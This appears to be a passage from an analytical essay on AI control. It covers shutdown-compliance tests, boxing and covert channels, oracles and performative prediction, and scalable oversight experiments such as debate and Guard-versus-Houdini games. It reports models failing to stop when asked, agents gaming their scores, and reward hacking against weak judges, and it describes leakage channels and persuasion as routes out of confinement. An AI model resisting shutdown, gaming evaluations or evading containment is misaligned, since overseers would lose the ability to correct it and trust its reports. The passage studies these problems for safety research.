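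This is good evidence against a general drive to survive, at least in that setting. A critic in the comments replied that it is no evidence against instrumental reasoning, since the models may see that shutdown would hinder their task but care more about explicit instructions. One of the investigators distinguished this narrow, task-specific reasoning from a general tendency toward self-preservation, and saw no sign of the latter. Both have a point, because a coffee-fetching robot needs only the narrow kind of reasoning to resist shutdown, but people can remove its reason to resist by making clear which instruction takes priority, if they think of it in advance.

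#### Tests on newer models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models by inserting stop requests into recorded sessions of software work. It can also be unclear whether a request comes from someone entitled to make it, so in the main tests a model could ask for a check of the request's digital signature before deciding. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent in sessions with real developers.

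The table shows the results for the command-line tasks. In the last column, the request was a fake hidden in a file or query result, so stopping was the wrong response.

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check available | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
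| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to check whether a stop request was genuine, the models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably tended to obey fake ones too. This fits the off-switch game's distinction between a human pressing the switch and lightning triggering it, because a stop signal is worth following only if it comes from someone whose judgement matters. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be reasonable suspicion, which designers can reduce with better authentication.

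In the developer sessions, about 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. In some of these cases, the model's aim was to finish or submit its work first. In others, it agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing, which looks more like a slip than resistance. Requests that said the task had been cancelled produced the fewest failures in all three settings. This fits the coffee argument, since a cancelled task gives no reason to keep going, but the wording of the requests also differed in other ways.

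Low failure rates on these tests are encouraging but cover only part of the problem. Biyani and colleagues gave the models goals in their instructions, and a model might resist harder for a goal it had picked up in training. They also measured only how a model responds to a request, so a model that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. The off-switch game predicts that a model will defer less as its understanding of the task increasingly exceeds that of the person stopping it. Neither Biyani and colleagues nor Google DeepMind varied this difference, so their experiments do not test that prediction.

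## What restrictions on access, output and task leave open

Designers who cannot rely on a system to accept shutdown can still cut its connections, fix the form of its answers or confine it to one job. Each restriction limits something specific, such as which machines the system can reach or how many bits it can send. The system's effects on the world are harder to limit, because they also depend on what people and other machines do with its work.

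### Sealing a system off

Computer scientists studied confinement long before most of them worried about superintelligence. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The customer needs the program's results, but the program might secretly pass the data to its owner. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

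- *Storage channels* are places such as files, where the program can write the data for its owner to collect later.
- *Legitimate channels* carry information to the owner by design. The owner has to receive a bill, for example, and the program could encode a few bits of data in the amount.
- *Covert channels* are effects that nobody intended as communication. A program can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine can read the pattern from how the machine slows down.

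Covert channels are the hardest to close. Lampson pointed out that, with a suitable code, a program can send a message reliably, though perhaps slowly, through any effect it has on the machine's performance, however slight. Total isolation would stop every leak, but he judged it impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. He proposed instead that the customer dictate what goes into each channel. The customer would calculate the bill from published prices, and the operating system would slow the program down or add unnecessary disk activity until its load matched the agreed pattern. A less demanding option is to tolerate some leakage and cap the rate. Both approaches require engineers to list all the channels first, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every one in even a moderately complex system.

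Lampson's rules protect the customer's data from the program's owner, but the customer still reads the program's answer. He noted that the answer might be wrong, and he saw no general technical remedy short of certifying the program. With an advanced AI system, wrong answers are a larger danger than leaked data, because the system might mislead the people who read them, and those people can also release it from its restrictions.

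The philosopher David Chalmers reached a similar conclusion in 2010 about what he called a "leakproof singularity", in which people would create AI systems inside a simulated world and watch them until they were sure the systems were benign. Chalmers thought a truly leakproof version was impossible, or at least pointless, because a useful system must affect people, and merely watching it lets information out. A system that understood human psychology could behave in whatever way would persuade its observers to release it. In informal role-playing experiments, people playing the AI have talked their gatekeepers into this. Chalmers concluded that designers would also have to keep information from leaking in, by not talking to the system, giving it no human texts and leaving few clues in the design of its world.

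Developers of current language models give them broad access to information rather than restricting it. As Aguirre notes, they train the models on a large fraction of all the good text that people have ever written. Some of this exposure is hard to avoid even in principle, because a system needs information about people to learn what they value, and the same information would help it to manipulate them.

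#### The case for boxing anyway

Containment seems much more useful for testing AI systems than for confining them permanently. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) examines how to build a container in which researchers can safely and reliably test an AI whose abilities and motives they do not know. Developers are unlikely to get a system's goals right at the first attempt, so they need somewhere to find their mistakes. A container that would not hold a superintelligence might hold a weaker system long enough for researchers to find its faults. Chalmers also thought imperfect confinement was worth having in the early stages.

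A follow-up by the same researchers, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), sets out three levels of containment and discusses which ones developers would tolerate.

| Level | Examples | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Firewalls, virtual machines, software sandboxes | Small enough for everyday research |
| Medium | Stopping the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs; independent live supervision | Noticeable, but costs stay within the same order of magnitude |
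| Heavy | A few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order; computing entirely on encrypted data; a data centre in a very inaccessible place | So large that anyone who accepts it falls behind competitors |

A superintelligence would need heavy containment, which developers in a race are least likely to accept. Light containment is also weaker than it sounds. Within the previous two years, every major virtualisation and sandboxing product that Babcock and colleagues examined had been found to have critical security flaws. Even a system disconnected from the internet might tamper with the tests or with the software that monitors it.

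In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider calls the search for a perfect balance between security and usefulness futile and recommends managing the risk instead. The impossibility proofs she relies on do not fully support her argument, but the recommendation is sensible without them. Two imperfect layers of containment are usually better than one, provided the same flaw does not break both.

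The more serious objection is that a box only postpones the decision about whether to release a system. Developers test a system in order to release it, so the box protects people only until testing ends, and it helps little if a dangerous system can pass the tests. A box in one laboratory also doesn't protect against a system that another laboratory runs without one.

### Systems that only answer questions

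An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. A deceptive oracle could manipulate the people who read its answers. Even an honest oracle poses a problem, because a forecast can change the outcome it predicts.

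*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose model rates a borrower as likely to default. The bank therefore charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments cause the default.

Suppose a newspaper's AI publishes its estimate of the chance of a run on a certain bank, and worried readers withdraw their money. The chance of a run would be 0.1 without a forecast, but it becomes 0.1 + 0.8p if the AI publishes the probability p.

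If the newspaper publishes that 10 per cent, the forecast becomes wrong, because publishing it raises the chance of a run to 18 per cent. If it corrects the forecast to 18 per cent, the chance rises to 24.4 per cent. An accurate forecast p has to satisfy p = 0.1 + 0.8p, so the only accurate forecast is 50 per cent. Publishing that makes a run five times as likely as publishing nothing, even though the AI has told the truth, stayed within its task and used only the channel its designers gave it.

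Retraining does not help, because each time the newspaper updates its model on the latest results, the forecast moves a fifth of the remaining way towards 50 per cent, where it settles. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point *performatively stable*, because retraining the model on the data that its own use produces leaves it unchanged. A later review, *Performative Prediction* (2023), compares stable points to echo chambers and notes that a different model might still have a smaller error.

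More than one forecast can also be accurate. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank for which forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would all come true. A newspaper that started slightly below 60 per cent and kept correcting itself would drift down to 10, and one that started slightly above would drift up to 90. Accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the forecast that saves the bank.

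#### What a reward for accuracy encourages

People usually train or pay forecasters with a *proper scoring rule*, under which an honest forecast gets the best expected score. One common rule is squared error. If the forecast is 0.7 and the event happens, the error is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.09. But these rules guarantee honesty only if the forecast cannot affect the event. The table shows what happens to the newspaper's AI.

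| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.100 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.154 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.154 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.100 |

The one accurate forecast gets the worst score, because an event with even odds is the hardest kind to predict. An AI that took its own influence into account would score better by pushing the bank towards near-certain survival or near-certain collapse, and here both would score equally well. If the risk of collapse without a forecast were 11 per cent instead of 10, the best-scoring forecast would be 100 per cent, and publishing it would raise the risk to 91 per cent.

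Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this defect in some situations, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common. For yes-or-no questions, designers can choose a rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to accuracy as they like if the forecaster's influence is limited, but no rule can do this for questions with three or more possible outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this problem in a model of yes-or-no questions with audits.

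Much depends on whether the AI takes into account how its forecasts influence outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several ordinary procedures, including repeated retraining on past outcomes and prediction markets, produce accurate or nearly accurate forecasts. Because these procedures treat each set of outcomes as given, they give the forecaster no incentive to manipulate them, but the newspaper still ends up publishing 50 per cent.

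#### Answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong proposed an ingenious way round this, the *counterfactual oracle*. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, explain how it works:

1. People ask the oracle about something measurable, such as a company's profit next quarter, and it gives an answer.
2. Occasionally, at random, an *erasure* occurs. Nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
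3. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads what it wrote, so it gains nothing by writing something manipulative. Its best strategy is to predict what will happen if its answer stays hidden. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal diagram. The actual state of the world no longer affects the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world.

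A counterfactual oracle asked about the bank would report a 10 per cent risk. A regulator probably wants that figure and could act on it quietly. If a newspaper printed it, the risk would rise to 18 per cent. The oracle has no motive to cause a run, but its answer can still make one more likely.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the difference with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a prediction of 6, and only a prediction of 10.5 would have been correct. The network's error fell to zero for predictions that nobody read, but not for those that people did read.

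The design also needs an automatic system that can score the answer and that the oracle cannot tamper with. If people ask whether a medical treatment will work, they must test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs, or the oracle has no reason to answer well. They also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might foresee this and predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

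Counterfactual answers are most useful as warnings. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospital models that predict which patients will soon be readmitted. When a model predicts high risk, staff arrange extra care, the patient stays well, and the prediction looks wrong. A counterfactual oracle would estimate the risk without the extra care, which is what the staff need to know. But to score it, the hospital would sometimes have to withhold a warning about a real patient. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the model of the world that the system uses for planning. Nobody would lose a real warning, but the answers would depend on how well that model represents a world without those answers.

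#### Very short answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can choose only from a short list of answers, in the extreme case just "yes" and "no". People read every answer, so the design relies on the list being too short to contain a message that would get the oracle released.

Limiting the length of each answer limits what a single answer can contain, but not what a series of answers can contain together. Suppose people consider any message of up to 5 bits safe and want to choose among 1,024 options, which takes 10 bits. They might ask two oracles for 5 bits each. If they cannot check the first half before they receive the second, the oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. Each oracle must also optimize only for its next reward, or it could spread a dangerous message over several of its own answers.

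Even a one-bit answer can also start a bank run, if it says that the bank will fail and readers trust the oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. Asking which shares will rise most this week is risky, since investors may buy the ones the oracle names.

### Tools, services and a scientist without goals

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed restricting what a system does with its conclusions. His *tool AI* would work like a map application, which calculates the best route and displays it but does not drive the car. People could look at the plan, ask for alternatives or ignore it.

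Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in 2016 that tools are under pressure to become agents. His economic argument is that waiting for a person's approval takes time, so a firm whose trading program can act by itself will beat one whose program only gives advice. His technical argument is that a system that can choose what to look at, which calculations to run and which experiments to try will often learn faster, and may become better even at giving advice. Aguirre reports that by early 2025 major companies were investing heavily in autonomy and had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent", as Gwern's argument would suggest.

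Gwern's argument is about incentives, which governments can change. Aguirre proposes strict liability for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, with legal protection for more limited ones. His version of tool AI may have some of these properties, but not all three at a high level, and its makers must be able to control it to a degree that matches its capability. Without such rules, a company can turn a tool into an agent with a short program that carries out the tool's recommendations.

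Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services proposal would divide work among services that each have one bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a part, and a limited budget of time and computing power. Each service would finish when it delivered its result. No single service would need long-term goals, but if each one's output went straight to the next with no person in between, the whole chain could still pursue a long-term goal. The proposal therefore depends as much on how people connect the services as on the limits of each.

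In 2025 the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use them to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. They propose using it for research and as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and a gate would block the action if that probability was too high. This resembles the gates that require proofs, but it could also cover actions about which nobody can prove anything.

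Critics doubt that such a system would stay non-agentic. Anyone could repeatedly ask it which action would most likely achieve some goal and have another program carry out the answers. Gwern's technical argument also applies, because a system that never chooses its own experiments may explain the world less well than one that does. Using the system as a guardrail partly answers this second criticism, since a guardrail doesn't have to outperform agents at their own work. But it does have to recognise harm in plans that may be cleverer than any it could produce, and its estimates are themselves forecasts that people will act on.

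### Predictable scope, unpredictable results

Supporters of restricted systems and people who distrust them often mean different things by "predictable". Aguirre separates a system's *scope* (the domains it works in), its *behaviour* (the sorts of things it does) and its *results* (its outputs). Narrow AI, such as Deep Blue, has predictable scope and behaviour, but its results may not be predictable. With general-purpose AI, all three can be unpredictable. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text accurately, and it developed many abilities that its trainers neither predicted nor intended.

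People often use AI to get results they could not have predicted. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that they usually don't need to foresee everything a system will do, as long as they can foresee whether it will succeed and be safe. It describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average score, 62.5 per cent. One does badly mainly on winding roads and another mainly in fog, while the failures of others follow no simple pattern. Passengers can use the first system fairly safely by keeping to straight roads, but they have no similar way to avoid failures that look random.

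Aguirre's distinction helps in judging what a system will do, but harm can also come from how others respond. The newspaper's AI covers one bank and publishes one number. Its designers can predict its scope and behaviour perfectly, but they can't infer from either how depositors will react.

### Four routes from a bounded task to an unbounded consequence

A system that never leaves its task can still have consequences that the task does not bound, in at least four ways:

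- **Unexpected means.** This is specification gaming, as when a program told to minimise a factory's recorded accidents finds that the cheapest way is to make accidents harder to report.
- **Side effects missing from the objective.** A self-driving car that minimises travel time may drive fast through puddles and soak people on the pavement.
- **Human use of the output.** The system only supplies information, and people do the rest. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that predict whether a hospital patient will die. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient then dies, and the record shows that the model was right.
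- **Interaction with other systems.** Each system does what its makers intended, and the harm comes from the combination. Suppose that other companies' programs start to withdraw deposits automatically when the newspaper's forecast rises, so that the chance of a run becomes 0.1 + 0.9p instead of 0.1 + 0.8p. The only accurate forecast is then 100 per cent.

Restrictions on access work best against unexpected means, since a program that cannot reach the accident records cannot alter them. They help little in the hospital case, where the harm comes through the one channel the system must have. Restrictions on output can make an answer easier to check, but they can also remove the context a doctor would need to doubt it. The interaction between the newspaper and the automatic withdrawals is the hardest to prevent in advance, because nobody changed the forecasting system and its designers could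 have tested it thoroughly without finding anything wrong.

None of these routes makes a catastrophe likely. Most puddles do little harm, and most forecasts have little influence. A consequence becomes large when many people rely on the same output, when the effects feed back into the system's data, or when nobody can undo them. People can check for these conditions before deploying a restricted system.

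### Penalising side effects

Designers can try to close the second route by adding a penalty for side effects to the objective. The main difficulty is that they do not know in advance which effects to penalise. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, explain that any model of the open world leaves things out, that systems often operate in settings unlike those where their designers tested them, and that users differ in what bothers them. Side effects can therefore occur even when the objective is reasonable and matches what the user wants.

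In one method they describe, the system learns a penalty from people's feedback and then minimises it, as long as performance on the main task does not fall by more than a fixed amount, the *slack*. Imagine that a car can choose among three routes:

| Route | Travel time | Pedestrians soaked |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 minutes | 12 |
| B | 22 minutes | 3 |
| C | 30 minutes | 0 |

The car takes route A with no slack and route B with a slack of 10 per cent, and it can take route C only with a slack of 50 per cent or more. The user decides how much extra time the car may take to avoid splashing pedestrians, and the designers don't have to rebuild the system. But the main task always comes first, so if every route within the slack does some harm, the car still takes one of them. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore consider the method unsuitable where safety is critical.

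The method also depends on feedback, which can be expensive, late or biased. A robot may detect that it has scratched a wall but have no feedback showing that anyone minds. Other researchers therefore restrict which features of its surroundings a system may alter, and have it ask a person when it is unclear whether a feature may be changed. This works for objects such as rugs and vases, but is much less practical when the features include public opinion or housing prices.

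A more general approach is to penalise any large change, so that nobody has to list the bad ones. The effect then depends heavily on what the change is measured against. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the penalty compares the world with one in which the robot did nothing, an intact vase counts as a side effect, and the robot has a reason to put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. Comparing the world with how it was at the start instead gives the robot a reason to stop people from changing anything. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both results by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and by penalising only the loss of options.

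Such penalties suit a robot in a room better than a system that gives advice. People ask for a forecast or a plan because they want it to change what they do, so a strong penalty on influence would favour answers that change nobody's mind, while a weak one would allow the bank forecast. To avoid both problems, the system would have to distinguish influence people would approve of from influence they would not, a distinction that general penalties on change were meant to make unnecessary.

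### A restriction that succeeds

A tic-tac-toe program shows what a fully successful restriction requires. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds one of two marks, so there are at most 3⁹, or 19,683, positions. A designer can store one move for each position in a fixed table and check the whole table. The program does not search for new methods, so it will not find an unexpected one. Its only output is the number of a square. The rules fully determine what that number does in the game, and nobody uses it for anything else.

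The original restriction works because the designer knows every output and every effect an output can have, not because the output is small. If someone used the same nine numbers to choose which of nine hospital patients to treat, the table, the code and the number of possible outputs would be unchanged, but a choice that was harmless on the board could kill someone. Nobody can list all of a chess program's moves, but the designer still knows every effect they can have, so a surprising move affects only the game. This is true of few of the jobs that people want advanced AI to do, since they want help with medicine, money and government precisely because the answers will have effects outside the computer.

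## Experiments in which weaker overseers judge stronger models

Few tasks are as closed as tic-tac-toe, so someone usually has to judge a system's answers as they arrive. With a superintelligence, the judge would be less capable than the system. Nobody can test that situation yet, so researchers run a smaller version in which a weak AI model supervises a stronger one on questions whose answers the researchers already know, and they count how often the supervision works. They call the wider problem *scalable oversight*, which is how to keep supervision working as the supervised systems improve.

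The results are evidence about whether control will fail in practice, but they cannot show whether it can be guaranteed. The researchers also know the correct answers, which people supervising a superintelligence often would not.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had small language models teach large ones. They worked at OpenAI and used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had taken about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. Their method has three steps:

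1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the teacher.
2. Let the teacher label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, the best the large model can do.

The *performance gap recovered* is the student's gain over the teacher divided by the ceiling's gain over the teacher. If the teacher scores 60 per cent and the ceiling is 90, a student that scores 75 has recovered half the gap, and a student that only copies its teacher has recovered none of it.

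The student models nearly always beat their weaker teachers. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model already knows how to do many of these tasks, so the labels only have to show it which task people mean. Students varied widely in how much they recovered of the gap between their teachers' performance and their own when trained on correct labels. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest teachers recovered almost none of it. Results were worst for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, where students recovered about 10 per cent and almost never more than 20. Developers use such predictions to train chatbots, so this was the task closest to real supervision.

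Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels, raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent for the weakest teacher and strongest student. As a means of control, this helps if the strong model disagrees because it knows better, but it would do harm if the model disagreed because it had different goals.

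The experiment was also easier than the real task in two ways that Burns and colleagues acknowledge. Large models were bad at copying the mistakes of small ones, but a superhuman model will probably understand people very well and might learn to predict what its supervisors would say instead of what is true. The large models had also read text by people who were good at these tasks, but there is no comparable record of superhuman performance.

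#### Later work on weak teachers

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves upper and lower bounds on the student's errors. The bounds depend mainly on the teacher's accuracy, how well its confidence matches that accuracy, and whether training ends before the student picks up the teacher's mistakes. To avoid passing on those mistakes, *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a predictor that uses the teacher's internal activity to estimate which labels are right, then trains the student only on those. With this filter, a chain in which each student taught the next did better than direct teaching. Burns and colleagues had found that chains without a filter helped with chess but not with predicting people's preferences.

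AI systems have since made the largest improvement themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a test of chat preferences and recovered 23 per cent of the performance gap between two small models. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97 per cent.

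According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also recovered 94 per cent on maths and 47 per cent on coding. Their second-best method made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance. The agents also tried to raise their scores without solving the problem, and the researchers had to find and disqualify those entries.

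The agents could improve so quickly because they could submit an idea and get back a score based on an answer key. Anthropic expects the hard part of such research to shift from having ideas to evaluating them, which is the original problem of oversight again.

### Debate

Researchers can try to help a weak judge reach better verdicts instead of learning from its verdicts as they are. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides. They hoped that telling the truth would be the best strategy, because an opponent can expose a lie. Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. The consultant has to argue for the wrong answer in half the cases.

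In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested both on questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. The debate result is encouraging because persuasiveness is one thing people fear in advanced AI.

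However, the debaters could quote from the story, and software confirmed that each quotation was genuine, so some of the benefit may have come from finding evidence rather than from judging arguments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested nine tasks, and in most of them the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But where nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over a weaker judge who answered alone. These less impressive results are more relevant to superintelligence, which would surpass people in reasoning as well as in information.

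#### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. The stronger model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

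Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points itself. Otherwise the judge tended to treat the criticism as testimony and summarise it. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. More rounds of argument did not help, since nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. As Elasky and colleagues say, five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers can test whether both conditions hold before they rely on a judge.

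Very weak judges may do better when models resolve their disagreements than when they debate them. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step until they reached a consensus, which the judge then checked. This beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but was 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for two stronger judges. It also relies more than debate on the two models not sharing a mistake, because once they agree, neither will point it out.

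#### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technical subjects that few of them would know. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the subject. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single consultant, it stayed about the same, at 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after. Groups whose members' votes were weighted differently did best, improving from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

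Model judges improved less consistently than human judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall may have been due to chance. Both models started out far more accurate than the human judges, so there were fewer errors for a debate to correct.

Carro and colleagues see their results as support for debate as a way for people to oversee AI. They do support it in direction, because debate moved people towards the truth despite their prior beliefs. But a judge who is right 57.6 per cent of the time on two-way questions is only slightly better than chance. That might be enough to train a system gradually over many verdicts, if the errors were random. It would be far too low for deciding whether to allow a single dangerous action.

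#### Training under a weak judge

A judge also has to stay accurate when its verdicts are used to train a model. The model gets a reward whenever the judge approves, and over many rounds it learns to exploit the judge's mistakes as well as to do the task. Exploiting those mistakes is specification gaming, which researchers call *reward hacking* when it happens in training.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. When the judge worked alone, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. When the same model also played a critic rewarded for finding errors, accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6 per cent with the judge alone, 74.7 per cent with debate and 77.3 per cent with training on the correct answers,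 so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and training on the correct answers.

The stability matters more than the two extra points. Without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop the training, so a method that slowly degrades could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed. When Kenton and colleagues made the judge weaker, adding a round in which the model answered the critic largely made up for the judge's weakness.

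They also report that in early trials with no limit on the length of the criticism, the critic soon won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this problem but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. In maths, designers can find the right restriction by looking at the correct answers, but they would need another way to choose it for questions that nobody can answer.

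### Skill at oversight as a rating

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures how quickly oversight gets worse as the capability gap grows, which accuracy on one test does not show. It turns oversight into games between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. Many models played both roles.

They used *Elo ratings*, which chess players use to compare their strength. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

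p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A Guard rated 200 points below its opponent wins 24 per cent of the time, and one rated 400 points below wins 9 per cent. Every model received one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini in each game. Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

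They propose that skill at any such game changes in three phases as a model's general ability increases. Below some threshold, the model cannot play at all, and slight gains in ability do not help. Above it, skill rises linearly with ability until the model plays as well as possible, after which further gains add nothing.

A counting game shows all three. Two players take turns to raise a count by one to four, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who says "16" can always win, because the opponent can only reach 17, 18, 19 or 20. By the same reasoning, 11, 6 and 1 are also winning numbers. Weak models wrote programs that played badly, better models wrote better programs, and once a model had found the winning pattern, its program could not be improved.

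The slopes in the middle phase matter most for oversight. If a gain in general ability helps Guards more than it helps Houdinis, progress in AI favours overseers, provided the overseers improve too.

| Game | The Guard's task | Who gains more from general ability | Guard's success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer after two Houdinis have argued | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, identify the hidden killer | Guard | 13.5% |
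| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Guard | 9.4% |

A gap of 400 means that the overseen system's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's. Engels and colleagues calculated the success rates from the fitted lines, using the best number of intermediate overseers for each game. A judge who picked a side at random in Debate would score 50 per cent, so Debate's rate of 51.7 per cent, though by far the highest, is barely better than chance. The rates fall further as the gap grows.

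#### Chains of overseers

Many plans for controlling superintelligence rely on a chain in which people would make sure that a slightly stronger system is trustworthy, use it to oversee a stronger one, and continue upwards. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step.

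Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of skill for both Guards and Houdinis, and the target is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. The outcome then depends on how Guards and Houdinis compare at the game itself.

| Number of steps | Overseer and target start level at the game | Target starts 400 points ahead at the game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
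| 4 | 52% | 2% |

If the first overseer and the target start level at the game, the game favours Guards, because a Guard with the same general ability as the target would be 400 points ahead of it. With two steps, an intermediate system is 200 points above the first overseer in general ability. Each overseer is then 200 points better at the game than the system it oversees and wins 76 per cent of the time, so the probability that both win is about 58 per cent (0.76 × 0.76). With four steps, each overseer is 300 points ahead and wins 85 per cent of the time, but the probability that all four win is only 52 per cent.

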